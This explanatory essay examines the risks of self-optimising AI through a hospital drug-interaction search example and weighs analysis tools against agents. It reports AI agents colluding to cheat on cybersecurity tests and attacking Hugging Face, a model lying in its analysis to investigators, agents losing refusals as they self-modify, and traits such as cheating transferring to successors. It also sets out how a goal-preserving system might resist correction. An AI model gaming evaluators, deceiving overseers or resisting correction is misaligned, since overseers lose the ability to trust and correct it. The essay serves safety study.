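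A score can also mislead without any gaming. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that solves all 100 of its tasks, but too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores zero. Each revision makes the program fast on one task and breaks it on another. This raises the score by one, and an automatic evaluator accepts the revision. After 50 revisions, the score has risen from zero to 50, but the number of tasks the program can solve at any speed has dropped from 100 to 50.

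The hospital could have the same problem if it tested each new search method on six months of records. The system might get better at finding harms that appear within weeks and lose the ability to find those that take years. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a much longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. They don't establish how fast the true score could fall if the system adapted to the schedule of these longer tests.

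Peter Bentley told Live Science, in *Could AI ever build itself?*, that self-improvement would require exhaustive testing in real-world settings, which he argued would eventually slow it down. Such testing would also be harder for an AI to game.

Agents can pursue a score in harmful ways even without changing themselves. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents worked together in July 2026 to cheat on cybersecurity tests, and attacked the AI company Hugging Face as part of their effort to learn how to exploit the grading system. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), attributes such behaviour to training by trial and error, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. After training, the system carries on as if the rewards were still coming. Bengio fears that more capable agents are also better at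 finding loopholes. If so, a self-optimising system may get better at exploiting its evaluator as its other abilities improve.

### Losing safeguards along the way

Companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as writing malicious software. If the evaluator counts only solved problems, a change that weakens those refusals does not lower the system's score.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in agents that changed their parameters, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows). In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked through a set of programming problems three times and wrote down the strategies that had helped, while its model's parameters stayed the same. In the workflow experiment, a program spent 20 rounds rearranging an agent's steps to get better results on coding problems. The researchers then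 gave both agents requests for harmful code and tested whether adding a short warning would repair the damage.

| Agent and measure | Before | After the changes | With a warning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Growing memory: harmful code produced | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Optimised workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Optimised workflow: harmful code produced | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

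The new workflow, which looked harmless, made three attempts at each problem and combined them into one answer, favouring the more detailed attempts. When a request was harmful, the more detailed attempts were often the more dangerous ones.

Changes to parameters had similar effects. Some models wrote their own programming exercises and learned by solving them. Their safety declined gradually over 200 training steps, although the exercises contained nothing openly harmful. Later safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the exercises. Another agent practised using a computer and concentrated on its own past failures. It stopped refusing harmful instructions and began to click on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

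The decline can also be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then gave an unjustified refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had linked refunds to high ratings, and its safety fell sharply.

In a related experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 histories in which a shortcut had earned good ratings. For example, a medical agent that had succeeded with reassurance and deep breathing in the past offered them to a user who had been shot. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5, took harmful shortcuts in more than 60% of cases when given these histories, and never did so without them. The researchers designed the histories to make the shortcut tempting, so 60% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

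The result for tools is harder to interpret. Agents built on eight leading models wrote a tool for one task and then reused it in a riskier one, and on average 65.5% of the second attempts were unsafe. That rate is worrying, but it isn't a comparison of the same agent before and after it acquired the tool, so the agents might have written equally unsafe code from scratch.

The memory results matter for analysis tools too. A tool that consults notes on its past successes could pick up bad habits, even if its model is frozen and nobody would call it self-optimising. If the hospital's tool remembered which reports the pharmacologists had praised, it might start to leave out the ones they found tiresome.

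One remedy is to include safety in the evaluator, so that the system rejects any change that lowers the refusal rate. This would have caught a fall from 99.4% to 54.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-improvement could even produce better safeguards if the evaluator rewarded them. But the test protects only the properties somebody thought to measure, and a system could game the refusal rate as it could any other score.

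### Traits that pass to a successor

A model can also pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, then train a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before the training.

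The instruction to love cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates. A student trained to imitate them can pick up the preference too, if it started from the same base model as the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises earlier work that traced the effect to a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have produced different outputs. When researchers excluded those positions from training, most of the effect disappeared.

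A self-optimising AI could easily meet these conditions. Suppose version 7 of the drug search writes practice cases for version 8, and both start from the same language model. If version 7 has learned to favour pairs that are easy to confirm, version 8 might inherit this bias even after engineers remove every practice case that shows it.

Researchers have since tried to transfer traits more serious than a fondness for cats. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, altered a teacher so that it cheated in a chess game that could be won only by cheating, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. They trained students on 100,000 lists of numbers from this teacher. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Students trained on numbers from other teachers did so in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers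 didn't by itself cause the cheating.

In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on its numbers answered in French 23.5% of the time when a prompt contained such a name, and never otherwise. This is more troubling than a simple preference, because a test without women's names would have found nothing wrong. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits may also transfer with the intended one.

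These results have limits. In the chess experiment and the main French experiment, the students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next numbers, which contain more information than the numbers themselves. When students learned from the numbers alone, the French habit needed 50 times as many lists and reached 17% at best. Dubiński and colleagues also tried to pass a letter-counting skill between unrelated base models, and found no transfer. They present their results as proof that transfer can happen, and don't claim to know how often it matters in commercial training.

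The best reason to be less worried comes from Nief and colleagues, who found that the effect depended on LoRA, a common training method that takes little compute because it leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. When they retrained all the parameters, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt was the same as in training, but in only 19.9% when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

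All the student models in *Beyond Owls* were trained with LoRA, so those experiments don't answer this objection. They weaken the point about prompts a little, since cheating at chess is very different from continuing a list of numbers. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models trained through the company's own service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose its training method. For now the risk seems real for developers who use LoRA and largely unproven for those who retrain all of a model's weights.

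Developers could avoid the problem by starting each successor from a different base model, but this would be expensive and discard much of what the last version had learned. Other defences are at an early stage. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) treats the transfer as drift that builds up during training and proposes a way to control it as it happens. The preventive methods reviewed in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) work only if the developer already knows which trait to look for. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify the trait from changes in the student's parameters, which would be more useful if the trait is unexpected.

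### How small risks add up

Suppose each revision of a system has a 1% chance of including a harmful change that nobody notices. The figure is only an illustration. The chance that 100 revisions in a row are all clean is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one harmful change is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If a reviewer catches nine in ten of these changes, the risk per revision drops to 0.1%, and the total risk over 100 revisions drops to about 9.5% (1 − 0.999^100).

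Both calculations assume that the revisions are independent. A harmful change in one revision doesn't affect the chance of another in the next, and the reviewer has the same one-in-ten chance of missing each harmful change, whatever it missed before. A second reviewer should make the process much safer, but only if the two reviewers make different mistakes.

| Review of each revision | Chance of at least one missed harmful change in 100 revisions |
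|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| One reviewer that catches nine in ten | 9.5% |
| Two such reviewers whose mistakes are independent | 1% |
| Two such reviewers that miss the same changes | 9.5% |
| Any number of reviewers, if every harmful change falls in their shared blind spot | 63% |

The outcome in the last row could happen without anyone intending it. A loop that drops rejected changes and builds on accepted ones gives the system a record of which changes pass review. If the system learns from that record, more of its harmful changes may be ones the reviewers can't detect.

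Shared blind spots also make multiple failures more likely. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the reviewer can't detect any of this system's harmful changes, and that otherwise it catches them all. It misses as many on average as before, but the chance that it misses two or more in 100 revisions rises from about 0.5% to 2.6%.

Reviewers are likely to share blind spots if they are copies of the same model, or if the system that makes the changes also reviews them. Investigators from METR had a similar problem after the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the records because people could not have read them all in time. They didn't notice the model lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

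The calculation also assumes that nobody finds a harmful change later. Suppose the hospital audits the system after every tenth revision and restores the last clean version if anything is wrong. If the audit finds every fault, the chance that the current version contains one never exceeds 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, even after thousands of revisions. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive of earlier agents makes this possible. However, restoring an earlier version doesn't undo what the faulty one did, and an audit that misses the same faults as the reviewer would add little.

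### Why a system can't fully verify its successor

It would be better to prove that a successor is safe before switching it on. Suppose the drug system accepts a change only if it can prove the change safe from a set of axioms and rules, R. The next change would hand control to a successor that also uses R. The system can check each proof the successor shows it, but to hand over completely, it has to establish in advance that everything the successor will ever prove is true. Because both use R, the system would have to use R to prove that whatever R proves is true.

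A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 rules this out. For any statement S, and any consistent set of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic:

if R proves "if R proves S, then S is true", then R proves S

If the system could prove that everything R proves is true, it could prove "if R proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem it could then prove that 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless. A consistent system therefore can't give this guarantee for its own rules, or for a successor that uses them. It may be able to give it for a successor with weaker rules, but a long line of such successors would become steadily worse at reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

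*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that the same difficulty arises when a machine rewrites its own code. One way to avoid this is to forbid the successor to act and use it only to find proofs, which the original system can then check. This is close to choosing an analysis tool over an agent. Another way is to restrict which parts of its code the machine may rewrite.

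Logicians have found less drastic ways around the obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify switching on the next and none falls below a set level of reasoning power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the usual assumptions about knowledge and belief so that the contradiction doesn't arise. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact proof with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

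The obstacle may matter less in practice than it seems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a proof about the outside world depends on assumptions about how likely different worlds are, so it is no more reliable than a statistical estimate based on the same assumptions.

Handing the decision to a separate program doesn't give a perfect guarantee either. Moser and colleagues show that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else because, as in *Pandora's Toolbox*, a candidate can run the gate on itself and then behave in a way that makes the verdict wrong. Hiding the gate's code makes such a candidate harder to write, but one still exists. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a related claim, that no algorithm can certify that safety will survive open-ended self-modification.

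These are worst-case results, and Moser and colleagues say that useful gates are still possible. If the gate has a fixed time limit and a finite list of candidates, it can run them all and compare their scores. The trick then fails because the troublesome candidate would have to run the entire gate inside itself and miss the time limit. But the guarantee covers only the score within that limit, and the program that went from 100 solved tasks to 50 still passed this kind of test every time. The theorems also don't apply to a gate that includes a person's judgment, though the person may still be wrong.

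Developers can rarely prove that a useful change is an improvement, a problem the Gödel machine shares, so they rely on tests. Moser and colleagues show that even an ideal gate that accepted only proven improvements would miss infinitely many real ones. A self-optimising system that relies on tests can make progress, but it also accepts some changes that only look like improvements.

### Would a system protect its own goals?

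In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a goal-directed system would try to keep its goals while it changed everything else. Suppose the drug system aims to find dangerous pairs and is considering a rewrite that would make its successor aim for short lists instead. The successor would find fewer dangerous pairs, which is a bad result by the system's current goal, so the system has a reason to reject the rewrite.

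In 2016, Tom Everitt and colleagues formalised the argument that an AI able to modify itself will preserve its goal. They found that this holds only if the system predicts how a modification will change its behaviour and evaluates the consequences by its current goal. Neither condition is guaranteed. A system that evaluated a modification by the goal it would have afterwards might well choose a goal that is easier to satisfy.

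Omohundro's argument is consistent with the agents losing their refusals. They were pursuing success at coding or high ratings, and refusing harmful requests wasn't part of either goal. They also had no procedure for predicting how a change would affect their later behaviour. His argument applies best to a more capable system, but even that system would need a way to tell whether its successor shared its goal.

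This tendency is welcome if the goal is right, because the system would help its makers to preserve it, but the system has the same reason to preserve a wrong goal. Suppose the drug system really aims to maximise the number of confirmed pairs, and the pharmacologists notice that it keeps submitting textbook cases and decide to give it a better objective. The new objective would lower the number of confirmed pairs, so the system should try to prevent the correction if it follows its present goal. A more capable system would be more likely to succeed.

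## How much capability is given up by keeping to analysis tools?

A hospital that never installs a self-optimising drug search avoids most of these risks, but it may miss dangerous drug pairs that such a system would have found. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen makes the best-known argument that tools give up a lot of capability. He argues that agents will be worth more money, because people want results rather than advice. He also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system learns better if it can choose its own data, computation and design. His agents both act in the world and improve themselves, so his argument is about these two freedoms together.

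### What a human step does to speed

Most people who ask for driving directions want to reach a destination, and would rather not drive there themselves. Branwen thinks most uses of AI are similar, in that people want a task done, so customers will pay more for a system that does it than for one that only gives them information.

One of his examples is YouTube, which used to recommend videos with a program that predicted what a user would watch next. YouTube replaced it with one that learned by trial and error which recommendations led to better results later. In a 2019 talk, the lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said the new program could lead users "toward a different state" instead of showing them familiar things. YouTube judged the improvement by its own measure, and some users might not consider it an improvement.

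A person who has to approve each step also slows the work down. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit. If people's steps take up a share h of a cycle, and everything else becomes s times as fast, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Suppose the hospital takes ten weeks to get from a suspicious pair to a warning. The pharmacologists' reading takes two of those weeks, and automated searches and laboratory tests take the other eight, so h is 0.2.

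| Speed-up of the automated steps | Length of the cycle | Overall speed-up | Further speed-up from removing the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 weeks | None | 1.25 times |
| 10 times | 2.8 weeks | 3.6 times | 3.5 times |
| 100 times | 2.08 weeks | 4.8 times | 26 times |
| Unlimited | 2 weeks | 5 times | Unlimited |

The cycle takes at least two weeks however fast the machines become, so the hospital can't gain more than a factor of five. The last column is more worrying. Removing the pharmacologists would save relatively little time at first, but as the machines improve, the pharmacologists' reading comes to account for almost all of the delay. Branwen expects the pressure to save time to push people out even when the AI that replaces them is worse in other ways.

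The argument is strongest where speed decides who wins. If a person accounts for half the delay in a share-trading program, the program can never run more than twice as fast while that person stays, and competitors that trade without one will beat it. But removing people also adds risk. Branwen mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost heavily because of faulty software, as an example of what can happen when the need for speed keeps a firm from having many people in the loop.

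In much of medicine, people's decisions are not the bottleneck. If the hospital had to follow patients for two years before it could confirm a pair, cutting out two weeks of reading would make the cycle less than 2% faster.

### What a system gains by choosing its own data

Suppose a drug starts to kill kidney cells at some concentration between 0 and 1,000 units, and a laboratory wants to find that threshold to within one unit. Each test shows only whether the cells live or die at one concentration.

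If the laboratory can choose each test after seeing the last result, it starts at 500. If the cells die, the threshold is lower, so the laboratory tries 250 next, and if they live, it tries 750. Each test halves the range, so ten tests divide it by 1,024, which narrows it to just under one unit.

If the laboratory picks concentrations at random, most tests land far from the threshold and add nothing. After 1,000 tests, the gap between the highest concentration that cells survived and the lowest that killed them is still about two units on average. Narrowing it to one unit takes about 2,000 tests.

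In general, the number of tests the laboratory needs to reach an error of ε is proportional to log(1/ε) if it chooses them well, and to 1/ε if it picks them at random. To make the error ten times smaller, it needs three or four more well-chosen tests, or ten times as many random ones.

Most real problems are messier than this toy example. Cells sometimes die for other reasons, so the laboratory would have to repeat tests near the threshold. Choosing tests one at a time is also slow, because each test has to wait for the previous result. If a test took a year, ten chosen tests would take ten years, while a large enough laboratory could run 2,000 random tests at once and finish in a year.

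An analysis tool can choose which tests to run and leave a person to run them. If a program printed "try 250 next" and a technician ran the test, the laboratory would still need only ten tests, because the saving comes from choosing informative ones.

Branwen applies the word "action" to many kinds of choice, including which parts of an input a network concentrates on, how long it computes, which examples it trains on, how its designers' settings change, and what it does in the outside world. Concentrating on parts of an input, called attention, is standard in language models, including those that only answer questions, so a tool can have that benefit. A self-optimising system can also adjust its own settings without acting on anything outside the computer. A developer who gives up agents can therefore keep some of these abilities.

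Some of the capability given up is valuable. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman strength, partly because it could explore positions that no human game contained. Hospital records have similar gaps, such as pairs of drugs that no patient has taken together.

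AlphaGo could lose a million games without hurting anyone, though, and the rules always settled who had won. Nobody can simulate the human body as accurately as a game of Go. Branwen also concedes that systems with more choices are harder to build, can take much more computing power to train, and don't always need less data. His argument therefore works best where a system can practise many times with little harm or expense and success is easy to check, as in games and much of programming.

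### Choosing experiments without pursuing a goal

Bengio and colleagues accept that a scientific system should choose its experiments, but deny that it has to be an agent to do so. Their Scientist AI would rank experiments by information gain, which is how much each result is expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right.

In the earlier example, the hospital's records left a 57% chance that a pair of drugs damages kidneys and a 43% chance that the patients' kidneys were already weak. Suppose a test on kidney cells would show damage 90% of the time if the first theory is true and 10% of the time if the second is. A positive result would raise the first theory's probability to 92%, and a negative one would lower it to 13%.

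Statisticians measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Before the test, the hospital has 0.99 bits of uncertainty about the two theories. The test should remove 0.52 bits on average, or about half. Another year of the same kind of records would remove none if both theories make the same predictions about them. The system would therefore recommend the cell test, and people would decide whether to run it.

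A real laboratory has far too many possible experiments to score one by one. Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to suggest experiments, favouring the more informative ones. To generate training data, the system would pick a candidate experiment and a theory, then predict the probable result if that theory were true. A guardrail would screen out dangerous or unethical suggestions. The designers would also have to rule out experiments that "gain information" by tampering with the measurements.

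The mathematics of choosing informative experiments is well established, but building a large system that can do this across the sciences without becoming an agent is still only a proposal. If it works, it will answer much of Branwen's argument about learning but not his argument about speed, because people will still run the experiments. A self-optimising laboratory could complete hundreds of rounds of experiments in the time a technician takes to do ten.

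Bengio and colleagues also leave some room for self-optimisation. In principle, they allow, trial-and-error learning could tune Scientist AI's settings, provided that it used fixed data and stayed inside the computer. Scientist AI would then be on the automatic-tuning rung of the ladder without being an agent in the world.

### Can an agent always match a tool?

Branwen offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always decline to act and only report its conclusions, as a tool does. If acting would help, it can act and do better.

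This is mathematically sound, because the best choice from a longer list of options can't be worse than the best choice from a shorter one. Branwen himself adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and must operate long enough for the gains to outweigh what it loses while learning this.

In a hospital, patients would bear that loss. Suppose the drug system recommends cancelling 1,000 prescriptions a month, and is right about 980 and wrong about 20. Each correct cancellation prevents one unit of harm, and each wrong one causes 20 units because the patient loses a badly needed drug. An agent that carries out all 1,000 cancellations prevents a net 980 − 20 × 20 = 580 units of harm.

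If the system only reports, the pharmacologists might catch nine of the 20 mistakes, roughly the rate at which very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions in the mammography study. Suppose they also reject 80 correct recommendations. They would then make 900 correct cancellations and 11 mistakes, for a total of 900 − 11 × 20 = 680 units, so the tool does better than the agent even though both use the same model. The agent would do better only if a mistake did less than about nine times as much harm as a correct cancellation prevents.

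Branwen could answer that a better agent would learn to leave doubtful cases to the pharmacologists. It might, but the hospital would then have to rely on the agent to identify those cases, and couldn't easily check in advance whether it would do so correctly.

The proof also assumes that the agent chooses by the hospital's standards. If its real objective is to maximise the number of confirmed pairs, more options let it confirm more of them, possibly with much worse results for patients. A tool with no connection to the prescribing system can't cancel a prescription, whatever it has learned, and the proof leaves out the value of that assurance.

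### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questions whether anyone needs a single powerful agent. He argues that people value AI for the tasks it performs, such as translating a text, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient. No single task needs every possible ability, so a collection of bounded services could cover all of them, provided that it included services for developing new services. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services.

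In the hospital, one service might search the records, another might predict how two drugs interact chemically, and a third might draft laboratory tests. When the pharmacologists wanted something new, a development service would help engineers build and test it. The search service would not rewrite itself while in use. Engineers could test each part separately, reuse the parts that worked, and have independently built systems criticise each other's results.

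Drexler's proposal goes beyond analysis tools in the strict sense, since some of his services are agents with limited tasks. He expects AI to speed up AI development, perhaps enormously, but argues that this can happen in a process that people direct, without a machine that modifies itself. He also argues that people can guide and monitor fast research from outside its central loop, which would avoid much of the delay implied by Amdahl's law. The hospital could similarly audit the drug search's methods every month instead of reading every file, but some mistakes would reach patients before the audit.

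The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander found the idea largely convincing in *Book Review* (2019) but raised several doubts. Some tasks, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack, have so few past examples that a system would need general common sense. Agents might turn out to be easier to train than services. At some point, a system that decides for itself what to look at might outperform one that doesn't, which is close to Branwen's argument. He also wasn't convinced that developers would never face pressure to build the more effective agent.

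Seven years later, Drexler's forecast looks partly right. Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), from the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, credits him with foreseeing that people would first encounter truly powerful AI as a collection of improving services rather than one inscrutable agent. The measured acceleration at Anthropic, which came mainly from AI assisting people, also fits his account of how AI would improve AI. But developers trained general language models that can translate, write code and discuss medicine, rather than building a separate system for each task. They then turned these models into agents by running them in loops, which takes much less effort than Drexler's argument suggests.

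Drexler has shown that broad ability doesn't logically require one self-modifying agent, but not that services will be as cheap or as good, or that people will be content with them. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he still maintains that structured workflows can steer even superintelligent abilities without autonomous agents with their own agendas. In his 2019 report, he admits that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that good services would make dangerous agents easier to build. He thought somebody would probably build them unless others actively prevented it.

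### Where people help and where they get in the way

Both Drexler and Bengio leave important decisions to people, so how much capability their proposals give up depends partly on how good those decisions are. Branwen uses "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a program, as a warning. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, he writes, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

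Many experiments have since measured how much people contribute to other kinds of work. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

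| Comparison | 2024 analysis, mostly older kinds of AI | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of +0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. The negative figures mean a person and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is fairly convincing.

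The 2024 analysis, by the same researchers, covered 106 experiments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in these experiments, people and AI together beat the better of the two by 0.46 when people were better at the task, but fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was better. In an example from *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. People must therefore have spoiled more of the AI's right answers than they corrected wrong ones. Out of 100 cases, for instance, they might have corrected eight of the AI's 27 mistakes and overruled 12 of its 73 right answers.

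The way people and AI share the work also seems to matter. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when each partner handled different parts of a task. People also improved more on their solo performance when the AI explained its answers. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's answers, right or wrong. Both findings can hold, because accepting more answers raises the average score when the AI is usually right. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these comparisons are exploratory and can't establish causes.

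There are other reasons for caution. Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone, and the results varied widely. Leaving out the eight most unusual experiments reduces the estimated loss from 0.35 to 0.20. AI agents did almost all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

These studies also measure only part of the capability given up by keeping to tools. The "AI alone" in them is usually a fixed model, not one that improves itself, so they measure the loss from leaving decisions to people but not the loss from forgoing self-improvement. They also mostly compare average performance, whereas the main purpose of a human check may be to stop a rare disaster. A pharmacologist who reduces accuracy from 73% to 69% might still be worth employing if she catches the one recommendation that would have killed someone, but not if she misses it.

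The sensible response is probably to give people the parts of the job that they do better. The program can rank two million pairs far more reliably than a pharmacologist could, so asking her to second-guess the ranking line by line gives her the work she is worst at. She can instead telephone a patient's doctor and find out that a "kidney failure" was a typing error.

### When competitors build the other kind

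Even if a developer would lose only a little capability by keeping to analysis tools, it might fear that a rival would take the advantage. Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to keep to analysis tools or build self-optimising AI. The numbers below are invented measures of how well each company does, with A's result first.

| | B keeps to tools | B builds self-optimising AI |
|---|---|---|
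| **A keeps to tools** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A builds self-optimising AI** | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B builds, A gets 4 by building and 1 by keeping to tools, so A builds. If B keeps to tools, A gets 8 by building and 6 by keeping to tools, so A still builds. B reasons the same way, so both build and get 4, although each would have got 6 if neither had built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

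An outcome is stable if neither company can do better by changing only its own choice. To make restraint stable, something has to remove the gain of 2 from being the only builder. Liability could do so by making a company pay for the harm its system causes. If the expected cost to each builder is 2.5, a lone builder gets 5.5, which is less than the 6 it would get if both held back. But if both are already building, each gets 1.5, and a company that stopped alone would get only 1. Mutual restraint and the race are then both stable. Only an expected cost above 3 makes tools the better choice whatever the other company does.

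Verification can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose A promises to keep to tools as long as B does, and has a 75% chance of discovering a breach in time to start building too. If B cheats, it gets 8 when A fails to notice and 4 when A responds, an average of 5, which is less than it gets by keeping to tools. With these payoffs, the chance of discovery has to be above one half for cheating to leave B worse off. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that uncertainty about the future favours cooperation and that carefully structured transparency can make verification possible. However, self-optimisation may be hard to detect, especially when a company's own engineers are part of the loop.

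A shared risk of disaster can also discourage building. Suppose each builder adds a 10% chance of a disaster that would lower each company's payoff by 25. A company that builds alone then has an expected payoff of 8 − 2.5 = 5.5, so mutual restraint is stable.

| Change to the game | Both keep to tools | A alone builds | A alone keeps to tools | Both build | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
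| None | 6 | 8 | 1 | 4 | Both build |
| Liability of 2.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Both keep to tools, or both build |
| Liability of 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Both keep to tools |
| 75% chance that the other discovers a breach and responds | 6 | 5 | 3.25 | 4 | Both keep to tools, or both build |
| Disaster costing 25, with a 10% chance per builder | 6 | 5.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Both keep to tools, or both build |

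The figures are A's results, and B's are the same with the roles reversed. In the last row, both companies build and each expects to lose 1. A company that stopped alone would expect to lose 1.5, because its rival would still expose it to half the risk. If a disaster meant a loss of more than 30, either company would stop alone. But if one builder alone creates the full 10% risk and a second adds nothing, no disaster is large enough to make a company stop alone, since stopping wouldn't make anyone safer. Both companies also have to fear disaster if both are to hold back. A company that puts the chance of disaster at 1% will expect 7.75 from building alone, and so will build.

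Real competition involves more than two companies, which makes an agreement harder to keep. If ten developers each had a 95% chance of honouring it and decided independently, the chance of all ten doing so would be about 60%.

The temptation depends on how much capability a company gives up by keeping to tools. If services like those Drexler describes, or experiments chosen by Scientist AI, gave a company using only tools nearly as much as its rival could gain by building alone, the gap of 2 might shrink to 0.5. A modest liability or a 15% chance of discovery would then be enough to make restraint stable. The gap would be much wider in a business like share trading, where a human step can halve a program's speed.

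## Should humans keep control of self-modification, and how could they?

The hospital could let its drug search rewrite itself and still leave some decisions to people. Their involvement would slow the search, so they need to add something that an automatic test can't.

### Reasons to keep people in charge

People who approve changes can stop a bad one before it does harm. Suppose the search's 40th rewrite makes it ignore kidney failures that take more than a year to appear, and nobody notices until the 90th. With good records, engineers can restore version 39 and test the later rewrites again, but they can't help the patients who took a dangerous pair in the meantime. Some mistakes might also leave people unable to correct any others. If Omohundro is right that a capable system would protect its goals, handing control to one with the wrong goal could be such a mistake, and a few weeks' delay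 is worth accepting to avoid it.

Delaying a change can also harm patients. Suppose an undiscovered pair of drugs causes two kidney failures a week, and an AI's rewrite of itself would enable it to find the pair. Reviewing the rewrite for two weeks would allow four more kidney failures. For ordinary changes, review is therefore justified only if it prevents more harm than the delay causes. This objection is much weaker for irreversible changes.

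Another reason for human control is accountability. A pharmacologist can lose her licence and a hospital can lose a lawsuit, which gives both a reason to be careful. A program faces no comparable penalty. But a person's approval does little good if she could not have understood the change. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) how the nearest human operator can take the blame for an automated system that she barely controlled. Accountability improves decisions only if the accountable person has the time and authority to reject a change.

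The people a system affects should also have some say in how it changes. Patients might care more about a rare fatal reaction than about ten mild ones, and nothing requires a search that sets its own objective to reflect that preference. This is probably the best argument against letting a system choose its own goals. However, human control doesn't guarantee that the people affected have a say. An AI company's engineers can approve every change to a model without consulting the millions of people who use it.

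### Reasons to let the system decide

People are slow, and the mammography study and Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis suggest that they are often bad at correcting an AI. An automatic test applies the same standard to the 500th rewrite as to the first. When the test checks whether a new version finds more of 500 known dangerous pairs, a person who overrules it will usually make the decision worse.

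This is a good argument for delegating questions that have checkable answers, but not for letting the system choose the questions. The pharmacologists may be poor at ranking two million pairs and still be the right people to decide whether an easy textbook pair should count as much as a new discovery.

People may also be too slow to keep up with an opponent. *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a Huxiu column first published on the WeChat account of the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer, warns of hacking programs that upgrade themselves after each failed attack. If a hospital could change its defences only after a weekly meeting, such a program could make thousands of attempts before the defenders made one change. The case for delegating is strong here, but the hospital could give its defence system limited permission, such as to block connections for an hour, and require human approval for anything permanent.

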